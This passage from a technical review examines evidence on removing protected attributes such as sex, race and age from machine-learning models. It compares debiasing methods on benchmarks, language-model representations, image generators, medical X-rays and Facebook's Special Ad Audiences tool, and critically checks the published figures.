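On coloured digits, the filter with outside data had no breaking point. On Adult, accuracy on conflicting records rose by 56 points, while accuracy on aligned records fell from almost 100% to about 92%. If the test set shares its high-earning women with the balanced training set, the filter was trained on those women's records, though not on their incomes.

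On CelebA's conflicting images, the filter still scores slightly below chance. One reason is that much of the information about sex survives filtering. A classifier trained on filtered images identified a person's sex 85% of the time, compared with 98% for unfiltered images. Without the reconstruction loss, that figure fell from 85% to 71%, but average accuracy on the 23 targets also fell, from 82% to 44%. These checks used a filter trained on the original CelebA data, but they illustrate how closely sex is tied to other facial features in a photograph.

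It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing sex. Li and colleagues tried a simpler method that uses the outside images without labels. They trained an encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images, then trained a small classifier on the biased data. This raised accuracy on conflicting images to 43% with FFHQ and 44% with generated faces, about 70% of the filter's improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning better features from more varied faces.

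Tuning may also have favoured the filter. The filter's recommended weights are those that gave the highest target accuracy on the balanced test set, whereas Li and colleagues took the other methods' settings from the original papers, which studied weaker bias.

The filter does not need perfectly unbiased outside data. On the digits, it outperformed the ordinary classifier as long as colour and digit were moderately less correlated in the outside data than under extreme bias. Li and colleagues also did not balance FFHQ before using it.

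### Generated images and guessed labels

Another approach adds artificial examples in which the attribute has been changed, such as a picture of a blond woman altered to show a blond man. Li and colleagues compared the filter with four methods that do this using generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images:

| Method | Extreme bias, balanced | Extreme bias, conflicting | Original data, balanced | Original data, conflicting |
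|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 33.9% | 75.9% | 52.5% |
| CGN | 63.4% | 31.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| CAMEL | 64.2% | 32.8% | 86.5% | 82.7% |
| BiaSwap | 66.0% | 33.7% | 88.8% | 85.5% |
| GAN-Debiasing | 66.8% | 32.2% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| Filter without outside data | 66.3% | 32.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
| Filter with FFHQ | 71.5% | 47.2% | 90.9% | 88.1% |

On the original data, generated images raised accuracy on conflicting examples by 27 to 33 points. They did not help under extreme bias, where there are no conflicting images, because a generator cannot learn from such data how to change a person's sex without changing the hair. BiaSwap, for instance, needs conflicting images from which to copy the attribute's appearance.

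Only the filter had outside data in this comparison, because the other methods require target labels. Li and colleagues removed that advantage in a further experiment with pseudo-labels, which are labels supplied by a classifier instead of a person. They trained an ordinary classifier on the extreme-bias data, used it to label the outside data, and gave the combined data to every method. Accuracy on conflicting examples was then:

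| Method | CelebA | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.3% | 22.2% |
| Six existing methods | 41–47% | 47–58% |
| Filter | 48.7% | 60.6% |

The filter's lead over the best existing method shrinks to two points on CelebA and three on Adult. Most of its earlier advantage therefore came from having more data.

On Adult, the classifier that supplied the labels was right about only 1% of conflicting records, so nearly all of its labels follow sex. It is unclear how adding these labels could raise an ordinary network's accuracy from 1% to 22%, let alone BCL's to 58%.

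In another version of the experiment, the pseudo-labels came from a classifier trained on the original CelebA data. The filter then scored 78.8% on the balanced set and 52.7% on its conflicting half. These scores cannot both be correct if the two test sets are as described, because accuracy on the other half would have to be about 105%. Even if they were, they would not show that a method can overcome extreme bias, because the pseudo-labels would contain information the classifier had learned from conflicting images.

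### Whether newer methods move the breaking point

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, varied the correlation while testing BISE, a method that looks for a less biased network inside an already trained one. BISE keeps the network's weights fixed and learns which neurons or filters to switch off. It gives conflicting examples more weight in the classification loss and penalises information about the attribute in the remaining features. Optional fine-tuning then retrains the reduced network's weights, with examples weighted in the same way.

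Their coloured digits have a coloured background, which matches the digit in a fixed share of training images. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data, with H(Y|A) calculated from the aligned share:

| Aligned share | H(Y\|A) in nats | Ordinary | LfF | EnD | BCL | BISE | BISE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.078 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 0.042 | 75.1% | 90.3% | 93.9% | 97.7% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
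| 99.7% | 0.027 | 66.1% | 63.7% | 83.7% | 97.3% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

LfF loses its advantage somewhere between 99.5% and 99.7%. BCL, from 2021, hardly declines and beats the newer method at the two strongest correlations. Yet on CelebA, Li and colleagues found no clear difference between BCL and an ordinary network when 0.3% of the images were conflicting, the same share as in the last row here. The number of conflicting images was also similar, at about 180 digits and 280 faces. A method's breaking point therefore applies only to the data set and settings tested, not to other data with the same bias strength.

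De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested the two parts of BISE separately at an aligned share of 99%. Switching off neurons without either part gave 91.9% accuracy. Adding only the penalty on attribute information gave 91.1%, adding only the extra weight on conflicting examples gave 96.0%, and adding both gave 96.1%. The improvement came from the weighting, while the penalty mainly made the network smaller.

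On Corrupted-CIFAR10, where each kind of object usually appears with its own type of image damage, such as fog, the methods' gains do not simply disappear above a certain aligned share. EnD scored 11 points below the ordinary network at an aligned share of 95%, slightly above it at 98%, and below it again at 99%. BISE without fine-tuning beat the ordinary network at 95% and 98% but fell behind it at 99%. With fine-tuning, BISE stayed ahead throughout, though its accuracy fell from 57% at the 95% share to 34% at 99.5%, where the ordinary network scored 22%.

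The researchers were testing their own method, and one of them had also co-developed EnD, so this is not a neutral benchmark. For the digits, they chose among versions of the network using an unbiased validation set, which contains the kind of evidence that strongly biased training data lack.

The supplement to *Bias In, Bias Out?* raises the aligned share of the digits further, to 99.9%, which leaves roughly six conflicting images per digit. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 10%, chance level, and BISE alone reached 16%. Fine-tuning raised BISE's accuracy to 60%, with a standard deviation of nine points over three runs.

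## Experiments on erasing attributes from large pretrained models

The experiments on coloured digits and census records are small in scale. A large pretrained model, which one organisation trains on vast amounts of text or images and others reuse, represents each input with hundreds or thousands of numbers. This leaves far more room to store the target separately from the protected attribute, so the earlier limits might matter less.

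Experimenters check erasure by training a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the altered representation. If the probe succeeds, the method has failed to erase the attribute, so the result is not evidence about how much other information erasure must remove. The limits concern cases where the attribute can no longer be predicted and related information is lost with it.

### Replacing a fifth of the numbers erases almost nothing

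Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested an existing method called SFID on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one shared space. CLIP represented each face photograph from the FairFace dataset as 512 numbers. SFID finds the 100 numbers that best predict an attribute and replaces each with a neutral average. The other 412 carried nearly all the same information, so a linear probe's accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 94.0% for gender, from 71.4% to 70.9% for race and from 60.2% to 59.6% for age.

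Their own method, SPD, removes directions, which are weighted combinations of all 512 numbers. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats. The table shows how accurately linear probes could then read each attribute:

| Attribute to erase | Directions removed | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
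| Gender | 5 | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| Gender | 10 | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Race | 5 | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| Race | 10 | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| Age | 5 | 69.6% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| Age | 10 | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |

Hiding gender barely affected race or age accuracy, but hiding race thoroughly lowered gender accuracy by 26 points. The strangest result is in the last row, where removing five more directions made age barely harder to predict but destroyed most of the information about gender and race, so that loss can't have been necessary to hide age. Age may already have been close to unpredictable at 30% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compare this figure with 11%, the accuracy of guessing among nine equally common age groups, but always guessing the largest group would do better if the groups differ in size.

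To measure entanglement, they took the 100 coordinates that best predict each attribute and counted how many each pair of attributes shares. Gender and race share 37, age and gender 31, and age and race 20. They call this overlap severe, but two random sets of 100 would share 19.5 on average, so the overlap between age and race is about what chance would produce. Yet removing ten age directions more than halved the accuracy for race, so counting shared coordinates is a poor guide to what erasure will damage. They did not measure how strongly the attributes are associated in the photographs.

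Readability also says little about how fairly the model behaves. When CLIP sorted photographs into 52 occupations, the average disparity between groups was 11.6 without any intervention, 10.2 with SFID and 9.9 with SPD at five directions, while accuracy stayed between 51% and 52%. SFID had left the attributes almost fully readable and still achieved most of SPD's improvement. (The printed formula averages differences in how often the model predicts each occupation, which cannot exceed 3.8 percentage points for 52 occupations. The figures are more likely differences in accuracy.)

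### Hiding the attribute from stronger probes

A linear probe can't detect information that only a nonlinear probe can read. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* compares linear and nonlinear erasure methods on synthetic data, where the best possible result is known. The data are three-dimensional points from two groups, with 10,000 samples per group. The linear methods, LEACE and the repeated deletion of directions that SPD also uses, kept much of the information about the points but still revealed which group they came from. Two neural methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid group membership but squeezed the points into a small region and lost most of the other information. The paper's own method, which matches the two groups, revealed nothing about group membership and, where one-to-one matching was possible, kept the theoretical maximum of other information.

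Chowdhury and colleagues then erased gender from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and religion from representations of online comments. They call the comment representations GPT-4 representations, but the model they name is text-embedding-3-large, which gives 3,072 numbers per comment. In both cases, their method leaked clearly less about the erased attribute than all the earlier methods. It kept about as much of the original information as FaRM and KRaM, judging by how well a neural network could reconstruct the original representations. When they used the erased comment representations to predict toxicity, the scores depended less on religion and the error rose only slightly.

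These results are encouraging, but the guarantee of zero leakage does not carry over from the synthetic data, because the method needs each group's exact distribution and the researchers had to estimate it from samples. They also don't report how strongly religion predicts toxicity in the comments, so the small rise in error could reflect a weak association. Their probe had a single hidden layer of 100 units. Simai and colleagues warn that this kind of probe underestimates leakage, and use one with five hidden layers instead.

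### Gender and profession in language models

Simai and colleagues tested their encoder and decoder on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies with 28 professions. Before erasure, a probe could read gender from the language models' representations at least 99.4% of the time. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. After erasure, the results were:

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy before | Profession accuracy after |
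|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 84.8% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 83.4% | 81% |

The erasure succeeds but lowers profession accuracy, by six to nine points where gender is nearly unreadable and by about two points in LLaMA, where more of it remains. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, kept only 56% to 61% profession accuracy on BERT at the same level of leakage. So most of the accuracy that earlier methods lost was due to the methods themselves. The comparison probably overstates how well all of them perform, since the researchers trained each five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

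Nobody measured how well gender predicts profession here, but the theory suggests this should be a fairly easy case. Removing a two-valued attribute never has to remove more than one bit of information, which can leave much of the information about 28 professions intact. A yes-or-no target is a harder test. Simai and colleagues also tried one, predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad, with race inferred from dialect. Three kinds of probe predicted race with accuracy within a point of the 63.1% achieved by always guessing the same race. Sentiment accuracy was between 62% and 67%, compared with 55% for a constant guess. The results again omit the association between race and sentiment.

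The erasure was nearly complete. Simai and colleagues ran a statistical test for remaining dependence between the erased tweets and race. The test detected none in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with samples of 5,000 it detected some in 10 of 20 samples for the sentiment data and 13 of 20 for a related task. This remaining dependence may matter because the theory predicts that removing the last traces of an attribute involves the largest tradeoff.

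One of their experiments does measure entanglement, though for toxic language instead of a protected attribute. A probe could identify toxic prompts from the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The topic of a prompt alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so no method could lower the probe's accuracy below that figure and leave the topic intact. Their method lowered it to 77.1%, and the accuracy of a topic classifier fell from 52% to 45%. A competing method, MiMiC, lowered the probe's accuracy to 71.3%, but its transformation is reversible. Once the researchers had undone it, the probe was right 84.9% of the time, which shows that MiMiC had hidden the information from one probe without removing it.

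### Tying the attribute to one feature

None of these studies varied the strength of the correlation in a pretrained model. The nearest substitute is a simulation by Simai and colleagues, with artificial data and a small encoder. Each example has three independent features, U₀, U₁ and U₂, all normally distributed with variance 1. The attribute depends only on U₀, through the score

s = αU₀ + √(1 − α²) · noise,

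where the noise is also normal with variance 1. The attribute is the quarter of the distribution in which s falls, so it has four equally common values. At α = 0 it is unrelated to U₀, and at α = 1 it is a function of U₀. The encoder receives a 16-number mixture of the features and the attribute, and the researchers trained a new one for each of nine values of α.

The probe's accuracy on the attribute stayed near chance (25%) for every α, and U₁ and U₂ remained almost perfectly recoverable. Only U₀ became harder to recover. Most of it survived up to α = 0.5, and the loss grew as the tie became stronger.

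This loss is unavoidable if Z is independent of the attribute. The best prediction of U₀ from Z is then an average of the predictions for the separate groups, and each of those can vary no more than U₀ does within its group. The share of U₀'s variance that Z explains is therefore at most the square of U₀'s average standard deviation within groups, which is 78% at α = 0.5, 37% at α = 0.85 and 12% at α = 1. The limit is above zero even at α = 1 because U₀ still varies within each quarter. Erasure would remove nearly all the information about a target that depended on U₀, but none about a target that depended on U₁.

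### Overlapping concepts in image generators

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) study how to make an image generator forget a concept such as "horse" while it can still draw a donkey. They measure an overlap inside the model rather than a correlation in the data. The concepts they remove are objects, so the results bear on race or gender only by analogy.

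Each prompt is represented by its average activation in one layer of Stable Diffusion v1.4, halfway through generation. The activations of all prompts that produce a horse form the horse region. The entanglement coefficient, κ, is the share of the target concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, after every region is extended by a small margin. It is estimated from 50 prompts per concept, as the share of the target's activations that lie about as close to a neighbouring concept's activations as they typically do to one another. The estimate is 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles.

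Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. Let γ be the average distance by which the edit shifts the activations of other concepts, and let L be the fastest rate at which such a shift can change the probability of drawing a concept. Their lower bound is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

The argument has two steps:

1. Reducing the probability of a horse from about 1 to ε requires shifting each horse activation by at least (1 − ε)/L.
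2. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so the edit shifts their activations too.

The second step is weaker because κ measures the overlap as a share of the horse region, while the damage depends on how many of the other concepts' prompts fall in that overlap. If a small horse region lay entirely inside a much larger donkey region, κ would be 1, but few donkey prompts would be affected. The proof needs another regularity assumption to exclude such cases.

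Wang and colleagues then tested thirteen methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table below shows some of the averages. Indirect prompts mention only the surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack. The last column is relative to the unedited model.

| Method | Direct prompts that no longer give the target | Indirect prompts that still do | Neighbouring concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
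| None | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

UCE and SEOT partly fail to erase, while STEREO erases but heavily damages the neighbours. No method suppressed more than 90% of direct requests while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST came closest, suppressing 94.2% of requests and preserving 76.4% of neighbours. CPE suppressed 99.6% and preserved 71.9%, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable.

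The damage increases with κ. STEREO preserved 32% of the neighbours of castles and only 2% of those of dogs. It also shifted the activations of dogs' neighbours 3.4 times as far as those of castles' neighbours, close to the ratio of 3.3 that the bound predicts. This agreement is weak evidence, because the other three targets are animals with a κ close to that of dogs, so the test is little more than a comparison of two points. When Wang and colleagues added five targets with κ between 0.37 and 0.83, the share of neighbours that survived, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65% to 59%.

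The choice of neighbours also inflates the measured damage. The neighbours of dogs include puppies and labradors, and those of horses include mares and foals. A model with dogs erased *should* be unable to draw a labrador, but the test counts this as harm. Castles, by contrast, have neighbours that are separate things, such as palaces. κ also depends heavily on the stage of generation and the model in which it is measured. For castles, it rises from 0.27 to 0.77 at an earlier stage, and it is 0.72 in the newer model SDXL. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on how κ ranks the concepts, not on its absolute value.

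### Reducing a stereotype while keeping the attribute

A language model may need to identify a name as usually a woman's without predicting that a nurse is a woman. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove such stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B while preserving its ability to classify names. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. In each layer they switched off 100 features, chosen either by their effect on the model's answer or by their correlation with the demographic label.

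The model had to assign a race or gender to 400 names, for which correct answers exist, and a race, gender or level of education to 41 professions. For professions, Shan and Mueller measured bias as how far the model's answers were from a reference distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reference was equal shares for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education.

| Features switched off | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions | Change in bias |
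|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, by effect | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Race, by effect | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Education, by effect | – | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75.5% |
| Education, by correlation | – | 1.692 → 1.172 | −30.7% |

The rows for gender and race don't contradict the limits, even though bias fell with almost no loss of performance. The limits apply to representations that no longer contain the attribute, and here the model could still recognise race and gender, as the researchers intended. Nor do the results show that removal causes little loss of performance when the correlation is weak, because Shan and Mueller did not measure the correlation between demographics and professions in the training data. The profession task also had no accuracy to lose, since no profession has a correct race or gender and a model that answered at random would have no bias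 by this measure.

Education is different, because a person's profession does help predict their schooling. After Shan and Mueller switched off the features with the greatest effect, the model lost useful information and answered "bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Its answers for counsellors went from 75% master's degrees to 86% bachelor's degrees. The intervention increased bias by 75.5%, but switching off features chosen by correlation reduced it by 31%. The increase therefore came from a poor choice of features, not an unavoidable limit.

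The successes also depended on the profession, the choice of features and the prompt. Gender bias fell by 0.59 for cooks, 0.54 for chief executives and 0.54 for supervisors, which accounts for nearly all of the average reduction of 0.042 across 41 professions. Racial bias fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. Intervening on a different set of race features, chosen by correlation in the profession task, lowered accuracy on names from 94.9% to 81.1% and increased bias by 11%. When the prompt asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every intervention on race features made racial bias worse.

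Shan and Mueller also tested gender features on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Here each sentence has a correct answer, and in 240 of them the pronoun contradicts the stereotype of the occupation, much as a green zero contradicts the colour rule. Switching off the features with the greatest effect raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on all 720 rose from 78.5% to 81.4%, which implies it fell by less than one point on the other 480.

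## Evidence from real data sets and deployed systems

Corrupted digits and doctored photographs let researchers choose how strong the bias is. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) points out that they usually choose a correlation above 95%, and that bias in real data sets has a different distribution. Li and colleagues, however, describe strong bias as common in the real world. Their examples are CelebA, a brain-scan study of HIV and a diabetes data set, all of which can be checked against published counts.

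### How strong the bias is in real data

In CelebA, annotators labelled 234 of 84,434 images of men (0.28%) and 78,156 of 118,165 images of women (66%) as showing heavy make-up. One combination of target and attribute, men with heavy make-up, is therefore almost empty. But sex predicts the label much less well for women, so knowing it reduces the label's entropy from H(Y) = 0.96 bits only to H(Y|A) = 0.55 bits. Predicting heavy make-up for all women and no men is right 80% of the time, and always predicting no heavy make-up is right 61% of the time.

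This is still a hard case for removal. The base-rate gap is 66 points, so a predictor with equal prediction rates for men and women must be wrong on at least 27% of data like CelebA, while guessing from sex is wrong on only 20%. Reweighting would rely on the 234 images of men with make-up, each counting about 140 times as much as an average image. In batches of 128 images, 86% would contain none of them. H(Y|A) averages over the groups, so it can be high even when overlap barely holds.

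The HIV study compared brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy people. Li and colleagues call age a very strong bias because the patients were significantly older, averaging 51 years compared with 45. But a statistically significant difference can still be small. The standard deviations were 8.3 years for patients and 17 for the healthy group. *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets* (2019), which uses the same participants, gives an overall age range of 18 to 86. If ages in each group follow a normal distribution, knowing someone's age reduces the uncertainty about their diagnosis from 0.94 bits, H(Y), to about 0.79 bits, H(Y|A). The best guess from age alone would be right about 67% of the time, barely better than the 65% from calling everyone healthy.

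Li and colleagues report that among the 768 people in the Pima diabetes data, 352 of those without diabetes were young and 148 were old. These counts can't show whether age is associated with diabetes, because they leave out the 268 people who had it. If 70% of those people were also young, age would carry no information about the disease. Even if all of them were old, H(Y|A) would be 0.51 bits, so the data cannot be close to extreme bias.

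Medical images provide further cases. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, list how common several findings are in each demographic group of MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. The table compares some of these with the other data sets, in bits:

| Data set | Target | Attribute | H(Y) | H(Y\|A) | Share of uncertainty that the attribute removes |
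|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Digit | Colour | 1.00 | 0.29 | 71% |
| CelebA | Heavy make-up | Sex | 0.96 | 0.55 | 43% |
| HIV study | HIV | Age | 0.94 | 0.79 | 15% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Sex | 0.61 | 0.52 | 14% |
| Adult | High income | Sex | 0.80 | 0.77 | 5% |
| MIMIC | No abnormal finding | Age | 0.97 | 0.92 | 5% |
| MIMIC | Enlarged heart | Age | 0.61 | 0.59 | 2% |
| MIMIC | Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.4% |

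In the controlled CelebA experiments, existing methods stopped helping when H(Y|A) fell to between 0.03 and 0.09 bits. Every H(Y|A) value in the table is well above that range. The lowest, for collapsed lungs, is low because the condition is rare, not because sex predicts it.

These data sets are too few, and depend too much on what researchers happened to publish, to show how often strong bias occurs. Li and colleagues are most concerned about small data sets, where a combination of attribute and target values can easily be missing by chance. Some targets also depend on an attribute for biological reasons, as breast cancer does on sex. Still, none of the three examples supports the claim that real data commonly approach extreme bias.

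### Cases in which disparities fell

When the attribute predicts the target only weakly, removing it should cost little accuracy. The HIV study fits this expectation. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, used adversarial training to hide age from the features, penalising any correlation between the adversary's predictions and the true ages. They applied this penalty only to the healthy participants, so that it would not penalise features for differing between patients and healthy people. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two groups, and the last column measures how strongly the features depend on age, with zero meaning independence:

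| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Dependence on age |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 0.21 |
| Predict age as well as HIV | 74.2% | 0.47 |
| Adversary that uses squared error | 64.8% | 0.22 |
| Penalise correlation between age and the prediction | 73.2% | 0.15 |
| Adeli and colleagues | 74.2% | 0.05 |

Adeli and colleagues' method removed most of the dependence on age without losing accuracy. They suggest that accuracy rose because ordinary networks overfit to signs of ageing. But the network that learned to predict age did equally well, and with 345 participants a gain of 2.6 points is about one standard error. The result is better evidence that removing the dependence on age did not reduce accuracy than that it improved accuracy.

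Adeli and colleagues also trained networks to recognise gender in 1,253 photographs of members of parliament. For one type of network, removing information about skin shade reduced the average gap in true-positive rates between shades from 11.2 to 2.9 points and raised balanced accuracy from 90.7% to 94.1%. Most of this improvement didn't require removing anything, since a network trained to predict skin shade as well as gender reduced the gap to 4.2 points and reached 94.0%. They regard gender and skin shade as intrinsically unrelated, and trace the bias to the small number of darker faces in the images used for pre-training. They don't report the correlation between gender and skin shade in the photographs.

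A better-documented case comes from the published version of the X-ray study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. An ordinary network trained to detect enlarged hearts missed cases at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. An adversarial method that hides age from the features closed this gap, and the network still ranked patients with the condition above those without it about as well as before. Knowing a patient's age removes only about 2% of the uncertainty about this diagnosis, so the result is only weak evidence about attributes that nearly determine the target. Another method, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss and doesn't hide age, also closed the gap.

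The original gap also doesn't prove that the network was misusing age. Doctors found enlarged hearts in 23% of the oldest group's images and 7% of the youngest group's. A score that correctly reflects these risks will tend to be lower for young patients, so a single threshold will tend to miss more of their cases. Pfohl and colleagues make the same point about groups that really differ. Closing the gap can then make the scores less accurate estimates of risk. The networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (how well predicted risks match observed frequencies) when predicting whether an X-ray showed no abnormality. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85.

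Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC, covering four diagnoses, four attributes and six training methods. Among networks for the same task, those whose features contained more information about the attribute generally had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the networks predicted the absence of abnormalities. But these networks all learned from the same patients, so the association between age and disease was the same for each, and the experiment cannot show how strong that association must be before removing the attribute stops reducing bias.

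Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can be wrong, which is another source of doubt. If doctors had overlooked more enlarged hearts in young patients than in old ones, equal rates of missed cases on the recorded labels would hide unequal true rates.

### Whether the improvement survives at another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the MIMIC networks on X-rays from other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere too, but their fairness was less predictable. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, and three more had only a weak positive one. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs with sex and race combined, meaning that networks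 that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

A network trained on Californian X-rays wrongly classified sick women as healthy about as often as sick men in California. In Boston, the error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. An audit in California would not have revealed this gap. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to validate clinical AI on outside data, and recommend monitoring a model's fairness after deployment.

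The researchers also looked for a way to choose a network before seeing data from the new hospital. Across 42 test settings, choosing the network whose features revealed least about the attribute gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, adversarial removal transferred best. Testing only at the original hospital may therefore understate the benefit of removal.

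The strength of this evidence is hard to judge. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ for the advantage of choosing by attribute information, but their test cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴ when comparing two sets of 42 results, even if every result in one set is better than every result in the other. They apparently compared 1,000 resampled averages instead. If so, drawing more resamples would have made the p-value smaller without adding evidence.

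Yang and colleagues found significant differences between collections in the images themselves and in how common the diagnoses were, both overall and within most groups. A gap that widens at a new hospital could come from any of these differences, so comparing hospitals cannot isolate the effect of a changed correlation the way testing on a balanced set of coloured digits can.

### Whether "fair" representations stay fair on new tasks

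A company might share one representation among several teams that each predict something different. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) object in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that researchers usually test such a representation only on the task they used to train it. A representation reduced to a single yes-or-no prediction can score as well on that test as one that keeps much more information.

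Their benchmark, TransFair, adds four new tasks to each of two data sets:

| | Census data | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 183,896 people | 218,415 records |
| Attribute | Sex | Age, divided at 60 |
| Training task | Income above $50,000 | Presence of serious illness |
| Parity gap of an ordinary classifier on the training task | 6.5 points | 35.8 points |
| Parity gaps on the new tasks | 5.4 to 6.6 points | 17.4 to 39.4 points |

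Pouget and colleagues trained representations with five methods and many settings, then trained a small network on each representation for every task. The methods did reasonably well on new tasks that resembled the training task and much worse on unrelated ones. On unrelated tasks in the health records, networks trained on some supposedly fair representations had a larger parity gap than an ordinary classifier trained on the original data.

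Exact removal would have made this impossible, so these representations must still have contained information about age. The gaps may have been larger because training had discarded most of what was useful for the new task, so the small network relied more on what remained, including traces of age. The measurement may also exaggerate the problem, since Pouget and colleagues trained five classifiers on each representation and reported the largest parity gap among them.

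When Pouget and colleagues trained one of the methods, FARE, directly on each new task, it achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness, so the tasks were not inherently too difficult. Training FARE to reconstruct the original data rather than predict one target improved its results on unrelated tasks but worsened them on similar ones.

TransFair does not test strong bias, because it includes only tasks on which an ordinary classifier had a parity gap between 5 and 50 points. It excludes stronger correlations on the grounds that they might make fairness too hard to achieve at any useful accuracy. The failures on unrelated tasks therefore occurred at moderate correlations.

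Cerrato and colleagues tested more directly whether the attribute could still be recovered. They applied eight methods to six data sets, then used software that automatically searches for the best classifier to predict the attribute from each representation. With a strong enough penalty, this classifier did little better than guessing on representations from the four methods that add randomness or round the features to a few values. The other four methods, including adversarial training, often left the attribute recoverable at every penalty strength. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, adversarial training produced fairly equal decisions from a representation that still revealed the attribute, so anyone given that representation for another purpose could have used that information.

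Cerrato and colleagues offer a proof that such leakage is inevitable in deterministic networks whose activation functions never map two inputs to the same output. Their proof is less convincing than their experiments because they treat every layer as reversible, when a layer can also discard information through its weights, for example by giving a column for sex a weight of zero.

### An advertising system without protected attributes

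The largest deployed system in this literature removed protected attributes in the simplest way, by withholding them from the algorithm. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found similar users. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing advertisements. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed that for housing, credit and job advertisements the tool would ignore age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and whom a user is interested in. It named the modified tool Special Ad Audiences.

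Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) audited the change from the outside in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They used public voter records to build lists of 10,000 people, varying the share of men from 0% to 100%. They gave each list to both tools, ran the same advertisement to the two resulting audiences, and compared who saw it. Unlike the medical studies, this design varies the strength of the skew.

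Removing gender made little difference. When the source list contained only women, the advertisement's audience was 96.1% female with the original tool and 91.2% female with the modified one. When the list contained only men, the audiences were more than 99% and more than 95% male, respectively. Removing age also made little difference, as lists of people aged 18 to 24 led to audiences with an average age of about 22 with either tool.

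Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated how many people from large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina each audience included:

| Original list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Modified | 62.3% | 12.3% |
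| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Modified | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these figures, the modified tool is no less skewed than the original. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 other lists for each race, the modified tool was slightly less skewed. They could not determine the race of most people in the audiences, so they treat this part of the audit as suggestive.

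The researchers then acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The modified tool's audience for a general job advertisement was 88% male, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. An employer relying on the tool to avoid discrimination would have shown the job mostly to young men.

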